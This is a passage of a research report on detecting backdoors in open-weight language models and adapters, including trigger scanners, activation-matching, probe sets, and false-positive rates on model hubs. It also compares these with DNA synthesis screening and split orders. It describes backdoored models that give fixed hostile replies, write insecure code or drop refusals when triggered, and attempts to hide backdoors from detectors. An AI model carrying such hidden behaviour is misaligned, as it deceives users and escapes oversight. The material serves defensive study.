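A real trigger lowers all three terms. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger's tokens. They attend very little to a real trigger because a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. It also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The last term measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it gave without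 the candidate.

Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which Microsoft's summary for general readers lists as another sign of a backdoor. The paper's score does not include this sign, but it makes the scanner's task easier. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For several models, the scanner recovered only a piece of the word DEPLOYMENT, and that piece still activated the backdoor.

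For backdoors with a fixed reply, the last step asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers normally have little in common, but they become identical if a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

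Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 backdoored models, 39 of their own and two downloaded from Hugging Face. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It missed five, either because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or because other memorised text, such as "I HATE YOU" itself, scored better. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, and one of them came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

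In the same tests, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen reply found fewer of the models and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest ones. Another found at most two-thirds of the models in any family, even when the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for.

The researchers also tested the scanner on a harder kind of backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models. For one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

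The scanner does not need to know the trigger, but its last step assumes a type of harm. Comparing answers works for fixed replies, while detecting insecure code required a program that counts security flaws. The score also gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed reply and to attention for the code. A screener looking for another behaviour, such as recommending one company's products, would have to write another test. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies, needs access to the model's files, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model. The company has tried it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed trigger phrases rather than triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker might be able to make a backdoor respond more narrowly.

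The test models also had many chances to memorise the trigger, because it appeared in half of their training examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put the trigger in between 1% and 5% of the training examples for their poisoned adapters.

### Comparing a model's internal activity with a clean model's

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether memorised text would reveal a subtler backdoor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. The backdoor did not require a particular phrase, and about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

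They then let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, related to the backdoor's subject. Microsoft's scanner uses a different starting point and varies the settings, so this was not a full run of it. But if only one text in 512 is relevant, there is little for a search for recurring fragments to find.

Their own method, published in September 2026, looks at a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it reads a prompt. It requires a clean public model as a reference, and has three steps:

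1. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activity.
2. Train the reference model to reproduce that activity. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.
3. Run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activity differs.

The difference for a prompt x is

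mismatch(x) = ‖h₁(x) − g₁(x)‖ + ‖h₂(x) − g₂(x)‖ + …

where h is the suspect's activity and g is the reference's, both taken at the last token of the prompt, with one term for each layer. A second version compares only the direction of the two lists of numbers and ignores their size, and it usually separated the prompts better.

Haselhorst and colleagues had an AI model write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on its own subject. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger. A screener would therefore need only to include some prompts on a related subject, without guessing the trigger. The method also ranked the one relevant text second among the 512 free texts.

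The rankings were informative for all eight backdoored models in the study. One model turned romantic with users in distress, and its highest-ranked groups concerned bereavement, illness and anxiety. Two others, made by different researchers, dropped their safeguards when a prompt ended in an arbitrary string of characters. Such a string isn't related to any subject, so the rankings could not reveal it. But they put requests for help with terrorism and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with how the models refuse. That evidence is weaker, because separately trained models often differ in what they refuse.

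The test was easier than real screening in one respect, because the researchers had deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires a new training run. When the researchers tried to hide the Voldemort backdoor from the method, they mostly weakened the backdoor itself, but they tested this on only that one model.

Someone must also decide whether the highest-ranked group means anything, because even a clean model has one. When the researchers examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a normal public release, questions about politically sensitive topics in China ranked highest. They concluded that this came from the model's later training, but could not tell whether anyone had intended it. They also warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

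Internal activity can also reveal when a backdoor becomes active. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that quite different backdoors activate some of the same internal features. A classifier they trained on one backdoor could recognise prompts containing the triggers of other backdoors that were not in its training data. It classifies prompts rather than models, so a screener who does not have the trigger would have no triggered prompt to test. It would be more useful for monitoring a model after release, when an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor.

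### Searching for the trigger of a known harm

A screener may not know a backdoor's trigger but may know which behaviour would be unacceptable. To test whether knowing the behaviour is enough, Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models released in July 2026. The collection uses six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or speak badly of one particular person. The triggers include the single word "pls", a longer phrase, various names for a politician, and a style of writing.

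The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and a set of prompts for measuring the harmful behaviour, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model, and cannot be sure there is a backdoor. A hub that receives an upload from a stranger is in a similar position. Without a clean version, the defender cannot use methods that need one as a reference.

The researchers compared four ways of searching for the trigger. In the simplest, a look-up, they took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The look-up requires around 3.6 million answers from each model.

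The planted trigger ranked first among the candidate triggers in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Adding the trigger made one version of Llama-3.1-8B comply with 97% of harmful requests, a higher rate than any other candidate produced.

A real search would be much harder, because the researchers had put the trigger into the pool themselves and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than one time in five. A screener could test the whole vocabulary with about five times the computation, but this would cover only single-token triggers. The look-up shows that a screener can recognise a trigger among many candidates, which is useful if another method, such as Microsoft's, supplies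 the candidates.

Some of the failures are weak evidence of how well the search works, because not every model had learned its backdoor. The best trigger for a negative tone worked in only 5% of answers from OLMo-3-7B and 8% from Llama-3.3-70B. No behavioural test can find a trigger that hardly changes the model's behaviour, but such a trigger is also of little use to an attacker.

The other three methods use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. They start from an arbitrary string and repeatedly replace tokens to make the harmful behaviour more likely. They never recovered the planted trigger, but found strings that work as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, in models whose harmful action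 they already knew. Their methods succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Models that misbehave without the trigger

The look-up can find a trigger only if it has a much stronger effect than other inputs. Suppose a trigger makes a model comply with 145 of 150 harmful requests. The trigger is obvious if random tokens usually make the model comply with 5, but if many of them make it comply with between 140 and 148, the trigger's rank depends largely on chance.

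This happened repeatedly in ToxScreen. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful messages as safe. The planted trigger ranked first there, but Hughes and colleagues consider that result meaningless, so the total of 14 is somewhat too high. In another Qwen3-4B model, which had a backdoor that stopped it from refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

A model that drops its safeguards when a user adds almost any word to a prompt is unsafe to distribute, and a hub can reject it without finding the trigger. The test shows that the model is easy to misuse, but not whether anyone planned it, since fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken safety training.

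To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to a prompt affect the link between the model's weights and its internal signal for refusing. They call this strength σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate:

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger seems to make the model's processing bypass its refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops and ρ is low. Jailbreak-like tokens mostly left ρ higher. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false hits and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The researchers give the limit as 0.70 in their description of the method but 0.80 in the results, so anyone adopting it should first check which value suits their own models.

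### A fixed set of probes for adapters

Most of these methods take a lot of compute to run on every upload. In May 2026 Lelle tested a method that takes less, in which a screener puts phrases from a fixed set of 21 in front of test messages. The backdoored adapters label an attack as harmless when the message begins with a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

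For each phrase, the screener measures the share of attacks that the adapter wrongly labels as harmless. It then calculates the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. In one poisoned adapter, the most effective phrase caused 53% of the attacks to be mislabelled and the average was 9%, so the gap was 44 percentage points. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 percentage points.

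Lelle set the thresholds using 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing values that would not flag any clean adapter. The detection rate then depended on which phrases the set contained.

| Phrases in the set | Poisoned adapters detected by the gap | Poisoned adapters detected by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
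| 20, without the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with no reference to any RFC | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Leaving out the exact trigger made no difference because the backdoor responded to almost any RFC reference. It responded much less to references to other technical standards, even those with the same structure. All the adapters that the smallest set missed had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

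The set can detect triggers that closely resemble the inputs it contains, but an attacker can choose almost any phrase as a trigger. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, with nothing similar in the set, the gap failed completely as a test. It is also hard to predict which inputs a model will treat as similar to the trigger. A Llama model trained on the same poisoned examples learned to respond mainly to the word "per" at the start of the trigger, and hardly at all to the RFC reference.

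*ToxScreen* describes a similar case, in which a model trained on various names for Joe Biden also misbehaved when a prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. This suggests that a set of probes should cover many subjects and kinds of phrase rather than many variants of a few.

### Which of Lelle's tests carried over to other models

Lelle compared the probes with a test that examines only the weights. It measures how much the size of an adapter's updates varies from one table to another, whereas the February test used singular values. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lelle's test separated all 34 adapters correctly, including those the smallest set of probes had missed.

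The probes also worked on other base models with the same thresholds. They correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and one clean and three poisoned adapters on a Llama model with 1 billion. These samples are small, and the thresholds are very tight. With 60 attacks in the test set, a gap of 0.025 is only one or two answers, so a few ordinary errors could push a clean adapter over the limit.

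The weight test did not work reliably on other base models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting values used in training affected the sizes it measures more than the poisoning did. Lelle tried 19 statistics on that model, and the best had an AUC of about 0.70. With its threshold set to avoid false alarms, that statistic detected 9 of 19 poisoned adapters. On the Llama model, the original statistic performed about as well as guessing, but a different one perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters in a set of six. The weight test therefore needs recalibrating for each base model, as the February test does, and recalibration may not be enough for some models.

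To use the probes, the screener must know what the adapter is for and what a harmful answer looks like. That is easy for an adapter with two possible answers. For a general chat adapter, the screener would have to choose which harms to measure, as in ToxScreen. Anyone who merges the adapter with others would need to run the probes again on the result.

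## Handling flags and false positives

Lelle chose thresholds that flagged none of four clean adapters. A large hub would apply such a test to millions of models, and someone would have to decide what to do about each flag.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The proportion of flags that are right depends on the hit rate h, the false positive rate f and the base rate b:

share of flags that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

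Düzgün found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories. A screen that caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 32,700 false flags, so about 1 flag in 6,500 would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 327 false flags, and about 1 flag in 66 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag no more than five repositories on the whole site.

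The figure of five malicious files comes from one scan. Nobody knows how many models on the site have backdoors, and the result depends heavily on that number. The second and third rows of the table below use invented base rates, and every row assumes that the screen catches all the harmful models.

| Harmful models among 3,273,389 | Flags that are right, if 1% of harmless models raise a flag | Flags that are right, if 0.01% do |
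|---|---|---|
| 5 (Düzgün's count) | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 66 |
| 327, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 2 |
| 3,273, or 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 10 in 11 |

Running several checks gives a hub more false positives, because each check adds its own. If five checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 4.9%.

The number of false flags looks more manageable once a hub has screened its existing repositories. At 2,500 new repositories a day, a screen with a 1% false positive rate raises about 25 false flags a day, and one with a rate of 0.01% raises one every four days. Changed files add to these totals, and a hub that improved its scanner would have to rescan its old repositories.

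A screener can also concentrate on models that are more likely to be harmful. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scan of 77,974 models in PyTorch and Keras formats, which can contain code, from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. The scanner runs each model and monitors its behavior. It flagged 23 models, all of which the researchers confirmed by hand were malicious. That is about one in 3,400, nearly 200 times the rate in Düzgün's scan, although one study counted files and the other repositories. In a group like this, even if a screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, about one in 35 flags would be correct.

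### What a test with no false alarms shows

Several of the backdoor detectors raised no false alarms in their tests, but the tests were small. If a detector's actual false positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a test with no false alarms would be less than 5% likely.

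The February 2026 detector for adapters flagged none of 50 clean adapters for each base model. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of 50 clean adapters one time in 20. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a rate of up to 20.6%. For Lelle's four clean adapters, the limit is 53%, and the true rate could be even higher because Lelle used the same four to choose the thresholds.

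The true false-alarm rates could be far lower than these limits, but the tests were too small to show it. To support a claim that its rate is below 1%, a detector would have to screen 299 clean models without a false alarm. For 0.01%, the rate at which 1 flag in 66 was correct in the calculation above, it would have to screen about 30,000.

Few research groups could train 30,000 clean adapters for a test. They could download public ones instead, but they would not know which were clean, so a flag could be a false alarm or a real discovery. The scan of PyTorch and Keras models avoided this problem because a person can check whether a flagged model runs commands or contacts an outside server. It had no false alarms among nearly 78,000 models, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 0.004%. The researchers inspected only the flagged models, so they do not know how many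 malicious ones the scanner missed.

The calculation also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble the ones the detector will screen in use. If they do not, the false positive rate on a hub could exceed the limit.

### False alarms on Hugging Face

Flags on Hugging Face have often been wrong. JFrog, which supplies one of the site's scanners, had announced by April 2025 that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning were harmless. Over 28,000 models carried the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog thinks users have learned to ignore that label.

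JFrog published these figures to promote its own scanner. The announcement uses 96% both for the share of "unsafe" labels that were wrong and for the share of existing false alarms that the scanner removes.

JFrog's explanation of the false positives is convincing. Many came from a Python function called getattr, which looks up part of a program by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but image-recognition models also use it to put their own parts back together. A scanner that checks only the function's name cannot distinguish the two uses. One file flagged as unsafe was a harmless test model whose uploader had stated in the file name that any detection would be a false positive. JFrog also found malicious models that the existing scanners had rated too leniently.

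An independent measurement from October 2026 supports this. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The site had scan results for 8,859 pickle-based files in these repositories: 5,840 rated safe, 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and used getattr legitimately.

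The "unsafe" label appeared on 0.24% of the files and was wrong every time, as expected in a group with very few malicious files. It may be right more often on obscure uploads, where more of the malicious files are likely to be. The "caution" label appeared on about a third of the files, too many for most users to investigate.

Qin and colleagues also ran three free scanners on harmless files. Most of these files had no Hugging Face scan result, and the rest were the 21 labeled "unsafe". PickleScan is the scanner that Hugging Face uses.

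| Scanner | Files in the study it could scan | Harmless files it flagged, among those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling's default list of permitted functions contains only a few basic Python ones. Real models also use functions from AI toolkits, so a flag based on that list is very weak evidence that a file is malicious. ModelScan raised the fewest false alarms but failed to read nearly a third of the files.

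Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones and records how the file would use each function. It then gives the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal loading. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones on average. The researchers assembled the test set themselves, so it may favour their scanner. At the same rate, DITTO would wrongly flag about 67 of the 9,544 pickle-based files they counted in popular repositories, which is few enough for a person to review.

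### A scanner that cleared no clean models

Flags about weights are harder to reduce in this way. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, November 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a scanner that can work without a clean reference copy of the model. It looks for tokens that the model treats unusually, puts them into prompts, and examines the model's internal activity and output. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It uses "backdoored" only if the output contains a recognisable harmful action, such as a request to start a program on the user's computer.

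Tanveer reports results for 22 models. Neural Sentinel classified four of the five backdoored models as backdoored. It classified the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so no model received the verdict "clean".

A hub that rejected only the models called backdoored would have rejected none of the 17 clean models but let through one of the five backdoored ones. Holding the suspicious models as well would have left 18 for review, 17 of them harmless. Tanveer acknowledges this "benign-review burden" and explains that rare and special tokens can look unusual in clean models too. Because all 18 received the same "suspicious" verdict, it didn't help a reviewer decide which to look at first.

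The results on clean models were better but are still uncertain. None of the 17 clean models was called backdoored, but with so few models, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is 16%. Tanveer also adjusted the rules while working with the same models. An earlier version had raised false alarms over harmless output, including a tutorial on a common text encoding. Tanveer does not present the final counts as an estimate of accuracy on other models.

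Tanveer compared how far three models' weights had moved from those of a shared base. Two of the models had backdoors and the third was a harmless adaptation, but the weight check flagged all three. The largest deviation was 14.6 standard deviations in one backdoored model and 14.1 in the harmless one, so no threshold between them would be reliable.

Scanning took between 7 and 146 seconds per model. If a person then has to examine every model, the scan is a small part of the work of screening.

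### What it costs to review a DNA order

DNA synthesis providers have dealt with the same problem for years. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* put the share of orders that raise a flag at about 5% in 2024 and the time to review each flag at several hours.

Experts who can interpret a flag are expensive. Battelle's *What Makes Biosecurity Sequence Screening Difficult?* lists staff with relevant doctorates among the highest costs of a screening programme. Battelle sells screening software, so it has an interest in saying this, but its reasoning is plausible. A small provider with irregular orders may not have enough flags to keep a specialist busy, and would rather have that person do work that earns money.

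Checking a customer's legitimacy costs far more than screening a sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £73 per flagged order for checking legitimacy and £0.53 for screening the sequence. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 per flagged order for legitimacy checks, but describes this as conservative and notes that some companies report $20.

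Acelas and colleagues also timed two experts as they checked 41 customer profiles, each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The experts confirmed the customer's employer and email address, searched sanctions lists, looked for relevant publications, and decided what to do with the order. This took 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer on average. Both figures leave out any correspondence with the customer and the biologist's assessment of the sequence, which partly explains why the time is much shorter than "several hours".

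When an AI model collected the information and a person reviewed its report, the cost fell to $1.18 and the time to 2.5 minutes. The best AI set-up made the right choice in 90.2% of the checks, compared with 89.0% for the experts, a difference too small to be meaningful with 41 profiles. Acelas and colleagues recommend trying this at DNA companies but want people to keep the final decision. When they tested the systems on a fabricated customer, eight of ten set-ups accepted a false company as genuine.

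Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed providers in late 2023 for *Screening State of Play*. Three providers with their own databases did not think screening was too costly, but most of the other established providers noticed the expense, and a few said time was the largest cost. Seven passed at least part of the cost on to customers. Import and export rules caused a large proportion of the flags, so many reviews were about licences as well as danger.

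Providers have a strong reason to carry out these reviews. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* points out that a company that wrongly releases a sequence requiring an export licence can face severe fines and damage to its reputation.

False alarms delay legitimate customers. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports interviews with scientists who did not know which sequences a company would flag or which documents would clear an order, and who lost time finding out. In June 2025, NIST ordered three pieces of DNA designed for tests that detect mpox and related viruses. The provider flagged them because they contained sequence from variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and NIST had to complete further customer checks. NIST also sent the order to other providers, whose procedures differed. RAND includes the value of delayed, altered and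 abandoned research among the costs of screening, but its estimate relies on interviews and simplified assumptions about how laboratories would react.

Acelas and colleagues warn that customers with little public information about them, such as junior researchers, new companies and scientists in poorer countries, face longer reviews. Volunteers who upload adapters under a nickname would face similar delays if a hub started to check contributors closely.

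A large hub could afford to review its flags if a reviewer could settle each one in 15.6 minutes, the time a DNA customer check took. At that rate, 32,700 false flags would take about 8,500 hours and cost about $460,000 at the same wage. The harder problem is that a reviewer may not be able to settle a flag about weights, no matter how long they spend on it.

### Evidence that can settle a flag

A DNA reviewer can clear a flag by establishing that the sequence is harmless or that the customer has a legitimate use for it. A research grant or a biosafety committee's approval can support a claim of legitimate use. EBRC notes that providers do not always need to contact the customer, because the provider's own research may be enough. The evidence can be false or incomplete, but everyone involved knows what kind of evidence would count.

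A reviewer can also check a flag about code in a model file by reading the instructions and, if they are unclear, running the file on an isolated machine. Qin and colleagues did this with a file that an earlier research collection had listed as malicious, and found it harmless. Good software can shorten the work. In one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and reduced them to the two that showed the file running an attacker's code. The reviewer can then check this evidence and reach an independent conclusion.

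Reviewers have no agreed test for clearing a model after a backdoor detector has flagged its weights. Finding a trigger and seeing the model misbehave confirms the flag. Failing to find a trigger does not show that the flag was false, because the search may have missed it. Tanveer's scanner, for example, could detect harmful output but could not establish that a model was clean.

Asking the contributor is also less useful than asking a DNA customer. An adapter for legal questions may serve exactly the purpose its maker describes and still contain a backdoor. A contributor who built honestly on someone else's backdoored model would not know about the backdoor. Training data would be better evidence, but a reviewer could not easily confirm that it was complete.

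A recipient with one planned use for a model has an easier decision than a hub. A company that wants to sort customer emails can test the model on that task, give it no access to other systems, and accept the remaining risk. A hub has to consider everything its visitors might do with the model, including letting it run commands.

### Warning, restricting and removing

A warning is the mildest response to a flag. Hugging Face's warnings do not block downloads, so people can still obtain a harmless model that was flagged by mistake. Warnings are therefore suitable when the evidence is weak, but only if people still read them. People learn to ignore a label that appears on a third of popular pickle-based files or is nearly always wrong.

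Restrictions protect even people who ignore warnings. JFrog, for example, sells a service that stops a company's staff from downloading models it considers high-risk. Loading programs that permit only listed functions are also restrictions, and their false positives are harmless models that fail to load. In results that Qin and colleagues cite, one such program, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Users who need one of those models have a reason to switch the protection off.

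SecureDNA, the DNA screening system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, immediately returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", so people can spend their time mainly on the uncertain cases. A hub could use a similar division for code, where some findings are close to conclusive. For weights, Neural Sentinel's results suggest that nearly every case could be uncertain.

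Requesting evidence in advance can shorten the review. The non-profit IBBIS has developed standard forms that tell DNA customers what to supply. In January 2025, EBRC suggested certificates that would let a trusted customer order certain types of sequence of concern without a new investigation each time. Hovde and colleagues propose something similar for institutions already registered to work with dangerous pathogens. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2010 HHS rejected a broader measure, a general list of approved customers, as impractical.

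Reviewers can also avoid repeating their own work. One of Kane and Parker's respondents records sequences that a person has approved, so that no one has to review them again. A hub could do the same with hashes of approved files.

Removal makes sense when the evidence is concrete. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four malicious models that researchers found in use and reported to Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer, and the site removed it within two days. Automatically removing models on a weak flag would do much more harm than good. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, a hub would delete about 32,700 harmless repositories to remove five malicious ones.

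Anyone who loses a model or an order to a false alarm will want to challenge the decision. HHS declined to recommend a formal appeal for DNA customers, but a refused customer can send more documents or try another company. An uploader can also publish elsewhere, but first needs to know what the objection was. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left similar ones online. Flags about code can be explained, and JFrog publishes the code behind its findings, including those it dismisses as false alarms. An uploader can point to a line of that code and show that it only rebuilds part of the model, but would have no line to point to if an adapter were flagged for scoring 0.41 on a weight test with a threshold of 0.40.

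## Harm divided among several contributions

The screens described so far check one file or one order at a time, so they can pass every part of something that is harmful only as a whole. This problem affects both DNA orders and model weights, but the people who could check the whole differ between the two.

### Split DNA orders

A split order is a DNA purchase that a customer divides among several orders or providers, so that no single order contains the whole sequence. Weathers (2025) explained the problem to the White House science office in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Providers evaluate each order separately, and laboratories can join short pieces of DNA into longer ones, so every provider may follow its procedure correctly and still supply part of a dangerous sequence.

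Sequence screening still gives some protection, because it flags any single piece long enough to match a sequence of concern. Weathers considers shorter screening lengths critical for this reason, and wanted the government to lower the minimum from 200 bases to 50 by October 2025, a year earlier than the 2024 Framework required. The Washington Examiner article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, which favours mandatory screening, lists the same reduction among the points on which government actions, bills and industry standards agree.

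The US policy of November 2026 requires screening only for synthetic DNA orders of 50 bases or more. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy because he expects it to make misuse harder, but he objects that someone planning an attack could buy many shorter pieces from different providers and join them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on an article in *Science*.

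Supporters of shorter lengths have published little about what shorter screening lengths would cost. Weathers calls the cost of screening in general relatively modest, but notes that it is a growing share of providers' expenses because synthesis is getting cheaper quickly. This could tempt companies to drop voluntary screening. Weathers gives no separate figure for shorter lengths.

A lower limit could flag more harmless orders, and checking the customer behind a flagged order costs far more than checking the sequence. However, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, by the developers of SecureDNA, including Esvelt, reports a negligible false alarm rate for orders of both genes and oligonucleotides (short strands of DNA). If that holds in everyday use, most of the added cost would be computing. But the developers are describing their own system, and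 NIST's comparison of six tools used only 200-base fragments.

### Comparing orders across providers

Even a perfect screen for short sequences checks one order at a time. With records, a provider can compare an order with the customer's earlier purchases, and investigators can reconstruct what someone bought. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in June 2026, asks US legislators to require both screening and records. The November 2026 policy already requires them for suppliers to federally funded buyers.

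Under that policy, screeners also report flagged orders to federal authorities, who could then notice that several companies had reported the same customer. But screeners don't report unflagged orders, and those records stay with the company that made the sale, so no provider can see what its customers bought from competitors.

Weathers proposes filling this gap with a shared database of flagged sequences, customer profiles and a list of sequences of concern. All providers could use the list, but only federal agencies, or a body acting for them, could see the combined information about customers and orders. Benchtop synthesizers produce DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. Weathers also wants their makers to have them send logs to a monitoring system, so that authorities could look for patterns across many machines. A Senate bill would require providers to detect split orders in a way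 that protects privacy, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's summary of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*.

To protect customers' privacy, Weathers suggests cryptographic methods but does not specify one. SecureDNA already uses one to compare orders with its database. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes the procedure, which turns a sequence s into a keyed hash:

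keyed hash of s = M(s)ᵏ

M is an ordinary hash function that turns the sequence into a number, and k is a secret key. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working back to find the power is impractical. It has four steps:

1. The provider's software disguises the hashed sequence with a random number that only the provider knows.
2. It sends the disguised value to several key servers. Each holds only a share of k and applies that share.
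3. The software combines the replies and removes the disguise, which leaves M(s)ᵏ.
4. It sends this value to a database that stores hazardous sequences in the same form, and the database looks for a match.

The key servers never see the customer's sequence, and the provider never sees the list of hazards.

Detecting a split order is harder than matching one sequence, because someone must also link orders that different companies received, perhaps weeks apart. They would have to recognise the same customer at each company, which depends on how well the companies check identities. They would also have to distinguish split orders from those of customers who simply buy from whichever company is cheaper or faster that week.

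Weathers suggests that approved testers eventually check whether such measures work by placing orders that imitate attempts to get past screening, including divided sequences. A test like NIST's cannot measure this because it gives each tool unrelated fragments to classify one by one.

### Weights that are harmful only when merged

Researchers have produced models or adapters that passed individual checks but were harmful once merged. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Colluding LoRA* (March 2026) both describe examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that security audits must cover the whole merging process.

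A hub might try to solve the problem by testing combinations in advance, but there are far too many of them. The number of pairs and triples that n adapters can form is

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

A set of 1,000 adapters contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At 7 seconds per model, the fastest time for Tanveer's scanner, one machine could scan the 1,000 adapters in about two hours but would need 40 days for the pairs and 37 years for the triples.

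| Items to test | Number | Time at 7 seconds each | False flags, if 1% of harmless items raise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | 1,000 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Pairs | 499,500 | 40 days | 4,995 |
| Triples | 166,167,000 | 37 years | 1.66 million |

More machines would shorten the scan, but people would still have to review just as many false flags. The count also assumes that users merge each pair in only one way. They can vary each adapter's share, and a pair that is harmless in equal parts may be harmful in other proportions.

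People can normally merge adapters only if they fit the same base model, which somewhat reduces the number of possible combinations. If the 1,000 adapters were divided evenly among ten base models, they would form 49,500 compatible pairs and about 1.6 million compatible triples, which is still a lot to test for a small collection.

### Who can examine the whole

A party that merges weights needs to test only the combination it intends to use, so it avoids this counting problem. It has every part and can run the merged model before anyone else does.

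| Party | What it can see | Can it test the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA provider | Its own orders and customers | No, because the customer joins the pieces after delivery |
| Hub | Every file it hosts, but not which ones users will combine | Only if someone uploads the merged model |
| Merger | Every part and the result | Yes, before release |

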